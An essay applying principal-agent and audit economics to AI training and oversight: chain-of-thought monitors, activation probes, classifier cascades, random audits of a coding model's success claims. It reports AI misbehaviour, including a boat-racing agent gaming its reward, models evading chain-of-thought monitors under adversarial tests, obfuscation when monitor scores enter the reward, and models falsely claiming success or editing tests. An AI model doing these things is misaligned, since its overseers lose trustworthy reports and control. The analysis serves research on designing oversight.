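# Auditing and monitoring incentives when a model's internals can be inspected

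## Principals, agents and the ways a model can be inspected

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, and cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Economists have studied this problem for decades in relationships such as those between shareholders and managers, insurers and drivers, and regulators and banks. An audit is a costly check that the principal makes on selected occasions, while a monitor is a cheaper check that runs all the time and gives a score or a flag. Economists ask how often an audit is worth its cost and how much of the agent's pay should depend on the result. Developers of AI language models now face much the same questions, but unlike most principals, they can read much of what goes on inside the agent.

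A woman owns a café in a town she seldom visits and hires a manager to run it. She may not know the outcome, the manager's action or his type. The outcome is the week's takings. The manager reports a figure, and she can learn the true one only by paying somebody to go through the receipts, which economists call costly state verification. The action is what he did all week. Even if she knows the exact takings, she cannot tell whether they were low because he was lazy or because it rained. This problem is called hidden action, or moral hazard. The type is the sort of manager he already was when she hired him, such as careful or careless, honest or dishonest. This problem is called hidden type, or adverse selection.

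Each of these problems has a different remedy. Counting receipts establishes the outcome but provides little evidence of effort. A share of the profits rewards effort, but only if the reported profits are accurate. References and a trial month help the owner judge the manager's type. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies the last two problems to firms that adopt language models. A firm choosing a ready-made model is like someone buying a used car, and benchmarks serve as the inspection before purchase. Once the model is in use, the concern becomes its actions, such as answering a dangerous request it should refuse, and the remedy is to check its outputs. While a model is still in training, its type and its actions are harder to separate than a café manager's, because every update that discourages an action also slightly changes what sort of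 model it is.

A further difficulty is that successful audits give the owner a reason to stop auditing. Suppose the manager can pocket 200 a week by under-reporting and loses 800 if the owner catches him. If she counts at random in more than one week in five, he does better on average by being honest. But each count costs her 100, and if the threat works, every count finds nothing. She would save money by quietly skipping it, and a manager who foresees this will steal. Commitment is the principal's ability to carry out an announced audit policy even when an audit is no longer worth doing. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same tension between a model that solves problems and a second model that audits it. Stronger penalties deter misbehaviour, but they also weaken the auditor's incentive to audit, because auditing a mostly well-behaved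 population mostly uses up resources and produces false alarms. A developer can write a fixed audit rate into the training code, which is a fairly strong commitment as long as nobody edits the code. A budget for human review after release is a weaker commitment because it is easier to cut.

### What a developer can read

A model's outputs and actions are the easiest things to collect. They include its answers and, if it works with tools, the commands it runs and the files it changes. Another language model often reads them, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, that checking every interaction with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that pass text through the same layers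 several times, reports that monitors do much worse with actions alone than with the written reasoning. In several hand-picked examples from one small model, the final answer grew shorter and left out the explanation linking it to a cue in the prompt, although the reasoning just before it still stated the link.

That reasoning is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. Reading it takes the same kind of reader and adds more text. It is useful only under a condition set out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025): whenever a misaligned action requires reasoning, the incriminating part appears in the chain of thought in a form the monitor can read. The condition fails if the reasoning is illegible or encoded, or if the model never writes it down.

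*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, warned that access to a model's chain of thought may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Some evidence now supports this concern. The safety card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (quoted in Gizmodo, 2026). OpenAI's safety overview of the model (2026) concluded that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence for this came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, so the risk may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

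Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that turns them into a score for one property. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies the activation vector x at each token (a word or piece of a word) by a learned weight vector w, averages the results over the text, adds a constant b and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

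score = σ(mean of w·x + b), with a flag whenever the score exceeds a threshold τ.

Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed its activations while answering. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed nearly as well as language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that with GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, it added activation classifiers to its safeguards against cyber abuse.

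The expense of a probe is in training it, which requires labelled examples. A probe can fail badly on text unlike those examples. In the DeepMind tests, a plain linear probe fitted on short prompts missed 99 percent of the attacks placed inside very long ones. A better design, also fitted on short prompts, missed 3 percent, and fitting a probe directly on long prompts cost 22 times as much. All of these probes are meant to detect malicious requests from users. A probe for a model's own deception needs examples in which someone knows the model was deceptive, and those are much harder to get.

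### What a flag is worth

Every detector misses some bad cases and wrongly flags some good ones. Its true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. If 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, a detector with a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent flags 90 deceptive answers and 198 honest ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are right. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the rates to 60 percent and 0.2 percent. The detector then flags 60 deceptive answers and about 20 honest ones, so about three-quarters of its flags are right, but it misses 40 deceptive answers instead of 10. If only 10 of the 10,000 answers were deceptive, the original threshold would give about 9 correct flags and 200 false ones.

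Developers of monitors for ordinary traffic worry a lot about false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They weighted a false alarm on a harmless security question, which looks a lot like an attack, less than half as heavily as a missed attack. A good overall score also doesn't guarantee that a detector will be useful in practice. One common score, the area under the curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier findings that a detector with a value of .998 was not necessarily picking out malicious content, and that a critic with .94 could make results worse once its alarms triggered interventions.

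Cheap monitors and costly audits combine well, as economists would expect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a light classifier screens every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to a more accurate one. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the light classifier because a flag only triggers a second look. Together with newer models and software improvements, this arrangement cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with running one strong classifier on everything. When a linear probe did the screening and a second probe helped the strong classifier, the reduction exceeded a factor of 40, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic.

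### Four uses of a monitor's output

What a developer does with a flag matters at least as much as how accurate it is.

One use of inspection is to alert people or block a response while the model is in service. The classifiers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind work this way. These flags don't change the model's weights, so the model doesn't learn from them, though human attackers do adapt.

People cannot review all the training data, so a developer can also use a monitor's flags to choose which samples they check. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow bad data, lists auditing training sets for malicious or incorrect samples as one of its remedies. The flag affects the model indirectly, because the reviewer's verdict becomes the training signal. An answer that the monitor misses keeps whatever credit it would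 have had without review.

The most direct way to use a monitor in training is to include its score in the reward, for instance by subtracting it from the task score. Training then favours anything that lowers the monitor's score, including both good behaviour and obfuscation, which hides misbehaviour from the monitor without removing it. A developer can do this by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case at OpenAI, where language models that graded transcripts for the reward had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the damage, which had found the evidence reassuring.

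Finally, a monitor can inform the decision whether to release a model. Testing for hidden objectives at this stage differs from watching actions because it judges a whole version of the model, its type. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measures how far a model's activations have drifted along seven personality traits and uses the drift to flag dangerous checkpoints, the versions saved during training. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the safe ones. A release test does not alter the weights, but a developer who retrains after each failure until a version passes is selecting for versions that pass. If misses were independent, a developer who submitted 50 equally dangerous versions to a monitor with this miss rate would have about a 60 percent chance of getting at least one through.

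### What an incentive is for a trained model

Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive toward a behaviour when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour, whether or not the model reasons about reward.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose that on some programming task a model's policy, its learned rule for choosing outputs, takes a shortcut with probability p and does the work properly otherwise. Let the average rewards be r_s for the shortcut and r_h for honest work. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with one adjustable number setting the odds, each update pushes the log-odds of the shortcut in proportion to

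p(1 − p)(r_s − r_h).

Training makes the shortcut more common if it gets more reward than the alternative, and less common if it gets less. The size of the change also depends on the factor p(1 − p), because training can neither reward nor punish a behaviour the model never tries.

Audits can make honest work score higher than a shortcut. Suppose that, without audits, the shortcut earns 1 point and honest work averages 0.7 because honest attempts sometimes fail. The developer checks a random share q of answers with a detector whose true positive rate is 75 percent and whose false positive rate is 5 percent, and each flag deducts 2 points. The shortcut then earns 1 − 1.5q on average and honest work earns 0.7 − 0.1q, so honest work scores higher once q exceeds about 0.21. With no false positives, the threshold would be 0.20. The incentive comes from the difference between the two rates, so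 a detector that flags shortcut and honest answers equally often provides none at any audit rate.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 tasks, for a total of 240 runs, and found that incentive language in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62), though an experiment of that size could miss a small effect. Changing the computing resources the models actually received raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost.

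### How far the contract analogy goes

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) drew an early analogy between contracts and rewards. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts are always incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee every case or a court cannot verify it, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. If so, rewards will routinely be misspecified, and the sensible aim is the best incomplete design.

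Several parts of contract theory do not carry over directly to training a model. An employer who offers a larger bonus has to pay it, while a developer can double every number in a reward function for free. Nearly every contract in the economics literature is shaped by the need to match what the agent could earn elsewhere, but a model in training cannot turn the job down, so the developer does not face this constraint. A café manager cannot pay a fine larger than his wealth, which limits how far an owner can replace frequent counts with rare, ruinous penalties. Wealth does not limit the penalties a developer can set for a model, but the practical limit is probably statistical, because a huge penalty that is almost never applied makes the training signal noisy. People also dislike risk, so an employer who ties pay to a noisy measure must compensate them for bearing it. Standard reinforcement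 learning maximises average reward, so the developer does not have to compensate the model for risk.

Economists' solution for a risk-neutral agent with enough wealth is for the principal to sell him the project for a fixed sum. The agent then keeps all the returns, so he has every reason to choose well. This solution is hard to apply to a model, even though a model might look like the ideal buyer. The project's returns reach the agent directly, but in training the developer has to measure them first, and the reward function usually fails to capture what the developer values.

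Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise a deeper objection to their own analogy. Human agents have interests of their own, but a designer sets an AI system's goal, so there might seem to be no conflict to manage. They answer that the conflict comes from the gap between the stated reward and the intended one. Training selects behaviour by the measured reward, much as a bonus scheme selects for whatever it counts, and this part of the analogy doesn't depend on the system earning wages or having a will to resist. In their example, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game, using the game's own points as the reward. The system learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

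## A lender who pays to check a borrower's report

Economists have a more exact answer to the café owner's problem of learning the week's takings than to her other two problems. If the takings depend only on luck, she doesn't need to judge the manager's effort or character. Townsend (1979) built the standard model of this situation in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* to explain why so many contracts ignore information that seems relevant. A small firm's bond pays the same in a good year as in a superb one, and an insurance policy with a deductible pays nothing for a small loss. If people could freely trade claims on every possible event, as the leading theory of markets assumed, payments would depend on outcomes in much finer detail.

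In the model, a borrower runs a project with a random return y. Both sides know the odds in advance, but only the borrower sees the result. The lender can learn it exactly if somebody pays for an audit. Before the project starts, the two agree on a payment R(y) for each possible return and on which returns will lead to an audit. Townsend at first assumed that a given return either always leads to an audit or never does. His borrower dislikes risk. The argument is easier to follow in the simpler setting of Gale and Hellwig's *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* (1985), where both sides care only about their average income and the borrower cannot pay more than he has.

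In Townsend's model, the fixed payment in a debt contract comes from the cost of checking the borrower's return. Risk aversion alone would not produce it. Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, works out what the lender and borrower would agree to if both could see the return for free. They would share each extra unit of return according to how risk-averse each of them is. A borrower twice as risk-averse as the lender would hand over two-thirds of every extra unit, in good years and bad.

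### Why the payment is fixed

The first step is to show that the best contract can be found among those under which the borrower does best to report honestly. Suppose that under some other contract the borrower does best to report 30 whenever the return is 50. Both sides can foresee this, so they could rewrite the contract to treat a return of 50 the way the old one treated a report of 30. The borrower then has no reason to lie, and both end up with the same money as before.

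Suppose the lender never audits a reported return of 70 or 80, and the contract charges 50 for the first and 55 for the second. A borrower who earned 80 will report 70 and save 5. The lender can only stop him by charging the same for both. This holds for every pair of reports that the lender doesn't audit, so the borrower must pay one fixed amount, D, after all of them.

Payments can vary after an audit, because the lender then knows the return, but they cannot exceed D. If the contract charged more than D for some audited return, the borrower would report an unaudited one instead and pay D. An audit that ended in a payment of exactly D would waste money, since the borrower would have paid that much anyway. So the lender should audit only when the payment will be less than D. She must audit returns smaller than D, because the borrower cannot pay D out of them, but she has no reason to audit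 the others.

That leaves the question of how much she should take after an audit. When both sides are neutral to risk, the answer is everything. Compare a contract that takes everything with any other contract that collects the same amount on average. The other one takes less from some of the low returns, so it needs a higher fixed payment to make up the difference. More returns then fall short of the fixed payment, and each of them requires an audit. The best contract is therefore

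R(y) = min(y, D), with an audit whenever y < D.

This is an ordinary debt with face value D. The borrower repays D if he can. Otherwise he defaults, and the lender pays to find out what he has and takes it.

Townsend's borrower is risk-averse, so the contract treats the borrower less harshly in default. If the lender is risk-neutral and every audit costs the same, the borrower is left with the same income after any audit, and the lender absorbs the variation. Under some technical conditions, the lender still audits only when returns fall below a cutoff. The same contract can be read as insurance with a deductible, where the customer files a claim only if the loss is large enough, and the insurer then pays someone to inspect the damage.

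### A loan on an uncertain return

Suppose the return is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, an audit costs the lender 5, and she needs to receive 40 on average after audit costs. With a face value of D, the chance of default is D/100 and the average return in default is D/2. Her average income is then

(D/100)(D/2) + (1 − D/100)D − 5(D/100) = 0.95D − 0.005D².

Setting this equal to 40 gives a D of about 63. She audits 63 percent of the time, at an average cost of about 3.1 per loan. The project earns 50 on average, so the borrower keeps about 6.9.

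Other contracts leave the borrower with less. If the lender took a fixed share of the return, he would gain by understating it in any year, so she would have to audit every report. She would need a 90 percent share to cover the audits, and he would keep 5 on average. He would also do worse if she were lenient in default. If she let him keep a tenth of whatever an audit found, the face value would have to rise to about 73, she would audit 73 percent of the time, and he would end up with about 6.4.

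The formula also shows that some worthwhile projects get no money. The lender's income peaks at about 45, when D is 95, because beyond that point a higher face value adds more in audit costs than in repayments. A lender who needs 47 will refuse, even though the project earns 50 on average. Gale and Hellwig prove more generally that whenever costly bankruptcy is possible, the borrower and lender invest less than they would if both could see the return.

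### Auditing some of the reports

An audit rate of 63 percent is high, and every audit confirms what the borrower said. Townsend pointed out that the lender could save money by choosing at random which reports to check, and he considered this a major criticism of his debt result. He noted that regulators already timed bank audits somewhat unpredictably and that tax authorities were said to choose some audits at random.

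A case with two outcomes shows how much the lender can save. The borrower's income is 100 or 20 with equal chance. If he reports 20, he pays 20, but he loses everything if an audit shows he lied. The audit still costs 5 and the lender still needs 40. If she audits every low report, she nets 15 from each, so the payment P after a high report must satisfy ½P + ½(15) = 40, which gives P = 65.

Now let her audit a low report with probability q. Her costs fall, and the payment she needs after a high report becomes

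P = 60 + 5q.

A borrower with 100 keeps 100 − P if he is honest. If he claims to have 20, he keeps 80 when no audit comes and nothing when one does. So honesty pays as long as

100 − P ≥ 80(1 − q).

Combining the two gives q ≥ 40/75, or about 53 percent, and a payment of about 62.7. The average cost of auditing falls from 2.5 to 1.3 per loan, and the borrower keeps the difference.

With two outcomes this still looks like debt with cheaper collection. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, solved the problem for any number of outcomes, with a principal and an agent who are both neutral to risk. (The title alludes to Kurosawa's film about brigands who demand tribute from a village.) In their efficient schemes the payment rises with reported wealth, the chance of an audit falls with it, and the highest report never leads to an audit. Adding a middle income of 60 to the example, with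 all three incomes equally likely and the same cost and target, gives these terms:

| Reported income | Payment, certain audits | Chance of audit | Average payment, random audits | Chance of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 53% |
| 60 | 52.5 | 0% | 41.2 | 21% |
| 100 | 52.5 | 0% | 62.5 | 0% |

When the lender either always or never audits a given report, a borrower who reports 60 pays as much as one who reports 100, because she checks neither. If she instead audits reports of 60 some of the time, she can charge less for them without everybody who has 100 claiming to have 60. Payments then rise with income at every level, as dividends rise with profits, so the contract looks more like a share than a loan. The average cost of auditing still falls, from 1.7 to 1.2.

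A borrower who truthfully reports 60 pays 41.2 on average. He hands over about 52 at first, and gets all of it back if an audit confirms his report. The refund discourages lies. If the lender charged 41.2 with no refund, a borrower with 100 could claim to have 60 and keep about 46 on average, against 38 if he told the truth. With the refund and the higher initial payment, lying also leaves him with 38 on average, while the honest borrower with 60 still pays an average of 41.2. Border and Sobel conclude that honest agents should be glad of an audit, or at least not mind one.

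How often the lender has to audit depends heavily on how severely she can punish a borrower who lies. In the two-outcome example, if she could take everything he has and fine him another 325, auditing 10 percent of low reports would be enough. Larger fines would bring the rate as close to zero as she liked. Huge rewards for borrowers whose honesty is confirmed by an audit can have a similar effect. Border and Sobel therefore assume that the principal can neither take more than the agent owns nor pay out more than she collects. Without a limit on rewards, their problem may have no best solution, because the principal can always do better by offering a larger prize less often.

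Some principals face a limit on the number of audits instead of a price for each. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a principal who divides a good among n agents and can check only k of them. Her best scheme also uses random audits aimed at particular reports, but she has to distort the amounts she hands out too, because the threat of an audit alone doesn't make the agents comply.

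### Audits that make mistakes

So far, we have assumed that every audit finds the truth. The same reasoning applies if audits sometimes miss a lie, but random auditing becomes more expensive. If an audit exposes only 75 percent of liars in the two-outcome example, the lender has to check 73 percent of low reports instead of 53 percent. If it exposes fewer than about 56 percent, she cannot keep the borrower honest on these terms even by checking every low report.

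False accusations make rare audits with large fines riskier for honest borrowers. Suppose an audit exposes 90 percent of liars but also wrongly accuses 10 percent of honest borrowers, and the lender needs a liar's expected fine to be 36. She could audit every low report and fine anyone accused 40, or audit one low report in ten and fine anyone accused 400. Under both policies, a liar expects to lose 36 and an honest borrower expects to lose 4. But the honest borrower has a 10 percent chance of losing 40 under the first policy and a 1 percent chance of losing 400 under the second. If he cares only about his average loss, the second policy is better because it requires a tenth as many audits. If he dislikes risk, he may well prefer to pay for the extra audits.

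*Disputes, debt, and equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2019) builds this trade-off into a full model with a risk-averse borrower and a lender who can commit to any audit policy. It starts from Mookherjee and Png's 1989 theorem that when audits never err, the lender should not check any report with certainty, unless honest reporting is sure to ruin the borrower. Duncan and Nolan then let the audit return a noisy signal that never rules out any level of income. If audits are cheap enough, the best debt contract is again the standard one, in which the lender audits every report below a cutoff and none above it, even though she is free to randomise.

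One reason is fear of wrongful penalties. The other is that an audit may reveal that the borrower lied without revealing how much he has, so the lender cannot safely set the fine at everything he owns. With smaller fines, raising the audit rate from, say, 90 percent to 100 percent still adds useful deterrence, whereas with perfect audits and severe fines the increase would be unnecessary.

In a numerical version with ten possible returns, Duncan and Nolan varied how much an audit could reveal. When it revealed nothing, the best contract was a fixed payment with no audits. When it could return two or three different signals, the best contract was standard debt. As the number of signals grew, the contract looked more like a share, and with perfect audits it could get arbitrarily close to what the borrower and lender would agree to if both saw the return. Little earlier work had studied faulty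 audits in this setting. The working-paper version, Duncan and Nolan's *Disputes, Debt and Equity* (2017), mentions a 1995 model by Haubrich in which efficient contracts rarely use audits that reveal very little.

They also compared the model with data on small American firms. It predicts that 4.7 percent of borrowers default, against 4.0 percent in the data, and it gets the amount of borrowing almost exactly right. But they chose several of the model's parameters to fit those figures, which makes the match weaker evidence for the model. Even so, the predicted gap between the interest rate on loans and the lender's own cost of funds is less than half the observed one. The more useful finding is probably the qualitative one, that the accuracy of the audit can determine which kind of contract is best.

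### A lender who may not go through with the audit

Like the café owner, a lender who promises to audit at random will be tempted to skip the audits once borrowers report honestly, because she would find nothing. Border and Sobel's schemes add to the temptation, because she may owe the borrower a refund after an audit.

Krasa and Villamil (2000), in *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement is a Decision Variable*, drop the assumption that the lender keeps such promises. Villamil (2005) sets out the order of events in the lecture notes *Financial Contracts and Enforcement*. The two sides sign a contract, and the borrower sees the return. He then chooses a payment, which he cannot take back. The lender revises her beliefs about the return based on that payment. The two may agree to change the contract before she decides whether to go to court. Going to court costs both of them money, and the court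 cannot find quite everything the borrower has.

Krasa and Villamil show that, under certain conditions, simple debt is the best contract in this setting even when the lender can go to court at random. But if both sides can commit to their original plan, random enforcement is better.

Debt survives because the lender gains from enforcing it. A borrower in default pays nothing voluntarily, so the lender goes to court to collect as well as to deter. In the first example, with a face value of 63, the average return in default is 31.5, and she expects to gain 26.5 from going to court after paying the cost of 5. Suppose the borrower offers 27 to settle. She then knows that he has at least 27, and if any borrower in default with that much might have made the offer, she now expects about 40 from going to court, so she refuses. In good years there is little to renegotiate, because a payment of 63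 reveals only that the return was at least 63. Villamil's intuition for the result is that debt reveals as little as possible, so it gives the two sides few reasons to reopen the contract.

One of the conditions is that the lender can expect to recover more in bankruptcy, after costs, than the lowest possible return. The two-outcome example does not meet this condition, because a borrower in default certainly has 20 and the lender would get only 15 by going to court. The lender would accept 16 to stay out of court, and a borrower with 100 would make her the same offer.

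*Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement* (Lacker, 1989) gives another reason for caution. It studies a similar game in which one side decides, after receiving a payment, whether to call in an enforcer who can verify everything. If neither side randomises, the best contract is debt, as in Townsend. Lacker could not rule out in general that a contract with randomisation would do better, but he found that debt is still best in the special case where it costs nothing to prove that the borrower has nothing left but is expensive to establish how much he has otherwise. In his model the borrower also ends up paying for the audit, the opposite of Border and Sobel's refund, because the lender will not call in the enforcer unless she gains by it. Limited commitment therefore makes debt more likely without guaranteeing it. It can also leave some lying in equilibrium, a problem that also arises when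 developers train a solver and an auditor against each other.

### When a model reports on its own work

Part of the debt contract follows from the cost of verification alone. The lender cannot charge different amounts for reports she never checks, and she should aim her checks at the reports that would lower the payment, however accurate the audits are and whatever she can promise. Whether she checks every low report or only a sample, and whether payments level off or keep rising with income, depends on how often the audit errs, how large a penalty she can impose, how the borrower feels about risk, and whether the lender will carry out an audit that is no longer worth its cost.

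The same reasoning applies to a developer who rewards a model partly for what it says about its own work. Suppose a coding model states at the end of a task whether its program works, and the developer runs hidden tests on some of the programs. If she never ran the tests but still gave more reward for claims of success, training would favour claiming success every time. Unlike a borrower, who gains by looking poor, the model gains by looking successful, so the developer should check its claims of success. She can accept an admission of failure without running the tests, as long as it gets less reward than a claim of success.

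Suppose the model earns 1 point for claiming success, 0.4 for admitting failure and nothing for a claim that the tests refute. If the developer checks a share q of the claims, a false claim earns 1 − q on average, so admitting failure earns more once q exceeds 60 percent. If the model loses 2 points for a refuted claim, a false claim earns 1 − 3q on average, and checking just over 20 percent is enough.

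The case for rare checks and large penalties is stronger for a model than for a human borrower. Duncan and Nolan's borrower prefers audits that are certain to happen, partly because he fears a large wrongful fine, but a model trained on average reward doesn't need protection from that risk. If the tests wrongly reject 10 percent of working programs and the developer checks a fifth of the claims, an honest claim of success still earns 0.94 points on average. However, the model must be unable to edit the tests, because it might otherwise hide every failure, whereas Krasa and Villamil's borrower can hide only a fixed amount from the court.

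Costly state verification leaves out the agent's effort to produce the outcome it reports. Border and Sobel assume that the audit policy does not affect how much wealth the agent has, and this assumption fails in training. The 0.4 points for admitting failure make honesty more attractive when the program doesn't work, but they also reduce the extra reward for getting it to work from 1 point to 0.6.

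## An employer who can buy a better measure of effort

The café owner could not tell whether low takings meant a lazy manager or a wet week. Suppose she now knows the true takings and only has to pay the manager in a way that makes him work. If she ties his pay to the takings, it will depend on the weather as well as his effort. She can also pay for a better measure of what he does, such as surprise visits or a customer survey. Economists have worked out which measures she should use, how strongly his pay should depend on them and how much she should spend to make them more precise.

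### Which signals belong in the contract

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a worker who chooses an effort level a that nobody else can see. Effort and luck produce an outcome x, and the worker and his risk-neutral employer may also see a second signal y. The worker dislikes effort and risk. If the employer could see his effort, she would pay him a fixed wage for an agreed amount of it, and he would bear no risk. Because she cannot, she has to make his pay depend on x and y.

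She should pay more after results that hard work makes more likely, and less after results that it makes less likely. The best pay s satisfies

1/U′(s) = λ + μ · f_a(x, y; a) / f(x, y; a).

Here U is the worker's utility from money, f is the probability density of seeing x and y when effort is a, and f_a is the change in that density when he works slightly harder. Both λ and μ are constants, and μ is positive whenever the employer would like more effort than she gets. The left side rises with pay because an extra dollar matters less to a worker who already has more money.

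The second signal can affect pay only by changing the ratio on the right. It drops out of the ratio when the density splits into two parts,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a),

because the part that contains y does not depend on effort. Statisticians then call x a sufficient statistic: anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. Holmstrom proved that adding y to the contract can make both sides better off if, and only if, the density does not split in this way. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

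The owner should make the manager's pay depend on rainfall as well as takings, because low takings in a dry week are a worse sign about his effort than low takings in a wet one. This is true even though he doesn't control the rain and she can't learn anything about his effort from rainfall alone. She should not base his pay on a second copy of the till roll with random typing errors, because it only adds noise to what she already knows. In Holmstrom's own example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. If the machine can also fail because of a part he doesn't maintain, the employer should find out which part broke and, for the same running time, pay him more when the failure was outside his control.

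Even a very noisy signal has some value under this principle. If the employer gives it some weight in the contract, the improvement in incentives is proportional to the weight, while the cost of the extra risk is proportional to the square of the weight, so the improvement exceeds the cost when the weight is small enough. Holmstrom concludes that even the most casual supervision can benefit both sides, provided it costs nothing.

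The theorem also requires that the worker dislike risk and that, under the existing contract, he have a single best effort level that is neither the lowest nor the highest possible. The employer must be free to write any pay rule. If she has to use a simple one, such as a linear rule, an informative signal may not help. The theorem also doesn't measure how much a signal is worth, which she needs to know if signals cost money. She can save some of the cost by collecting the signal only after bad outcomes, or at random, much as a lender audits only some reports.

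Economists have relied heavily on the principle. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* says people consider it the most robust result in the theory of moral hazard, and notes that several researchers have judged chief executives' pay by checking whether their contracts ignore informative signals.

### How strongly to pay for a noisy measure

Economists usually put a value on precision with a simpler model, which *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out in a general form. In its plainest version, effort t adds t to the employer's profit and costs the worker ½ct². The employer sees t plus random noise with variance V, and pays a fixed sum plus α times what she sees. The slope α is the incentive intensity.

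The worker raises his effort until another unit costs him as much as it earns, so t = α/c. The noise makes his pay uncertain, and he needs ½rα²V in extra pay to put up with it, where r measures his dislike of risk. The surplus that the two can divide is therefore

α/c − α²/(2c) − ½rVα²,

and it is largest when

α = 1/(1 + rcV).

At this slope the surplus equals α/(2c). The fixed sum only settles how they divide it.

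Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in earlier work that a linear contract is best for a worker who adjusts his effort continuously while he watches his results add up. A bonus for reaching a target would tempt such a worker to ease off once the target was safe or out of reach.

Let r and c both equal 1, and suppose V is 1 when the owner looks only at the takings. The best slope is 0.5 and the surplus is 0.25. If rainfall accounts for three-quarters of the variance, she can correct the takings for rain and cut V to 0.25. The best slope rises to 0.8 and the surplus to 0.4. If she left the slope at 0.5, the manager would bear less risk, and the surplus would rise by about 0.09. The remaining 0.06 of the gain comes from making his pay depend more strongly on the corrected figure.

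A small cut in the variance V raises the surplus by ½rα² per unit removed. With r = 1, that is 0.125 at a slope of 0.5 and 0.32 at a slope of 0.8. An employer who pays a flat wage gains nothing from better measurement. The gain grows with the slope, and better measurement in turn makes a steeper slope more attractive, so the two should go together. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call this the monitoring intensity principle.

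An owner deciding whether to buy the rain record has to consider both at once. Suppose the record costs 0.2. When a unit of effort is worth 1 to her, the record adds only 0.15 to the surplus, so she should not buy it. When a unit of effort is worth 2, the surplus is four times as large at each level of noise, so the record adds 0.6 and she should buy it. She should then pay 1.6 per unit of the corrected figure, instead of the 1 per unit she would pay without the record.

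In all these calculations, pay is a linear function of the measure, and better measurement only makes the slope steeper. In Duncan and Nolan's model of a lender, a more accurate audit could change the form of the best contract from debt to something like equity.

### When the worker can raise the score without the work

In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, tried to improve her own performance rating by giving her students answers to a statewide test of basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the case in a footnote. The test may have measured students' knowledge fairly precisely, but she found a way to raise the scores without teaching.

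The linear model can include this kind of faking. Take away the noise, and let the worker add an amount m to the score at a personal cost of ½km². The score is now t + m, but only t is worth anything to the employer. A worker paid α per point chooses t = α/c and m = α/k, so he fakes more when faking is cheap. The surplus becomes

α/c − α²/(2c) − α²/(2k),

and the best slope is

α = k/(c + k).

With c = 1, the results are as follows.

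| Cost of faking, k | Best slope | Useful effort | Faking | Score | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faking impossible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Close to 1 | 1 | Close to 0 |

The score is 1 in every row, so an employer who sees only the score cannot tell whether the worker earned all of it or faked four-fifths of it, even when she has set the best slope for her situation.

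She can do much worse by setting the wrong slope. Suppose k is 0.25, but she believes the measure is slightly noisy and impossible to fake, so she chooses the slope of 0.8 from the rain example. The score jumps to 4, of which 0.8 is useful effort and 3.2 is faking. The surplus falls to −0.8, even though the scheme would look very successful from the score alone.

The formula for faking has the same shape as the one for noise, with 1/k in place of rV. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that one can choose the cost of manipulation so that the best incentives are exactly the same as with random error. But the two problems have different remedies. When both are present, the best slope is 1/(1 + rcV + c/k). If k is 0.25, cutting V from 1 to 0.25 raises the slope only from about 0.17 to 0.19, and the surplus grows by 0.012, compared with 0.15 when there is no faking. The owner would do better to spend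 her money making the score harder to fake.

### Tasks that compete for attention

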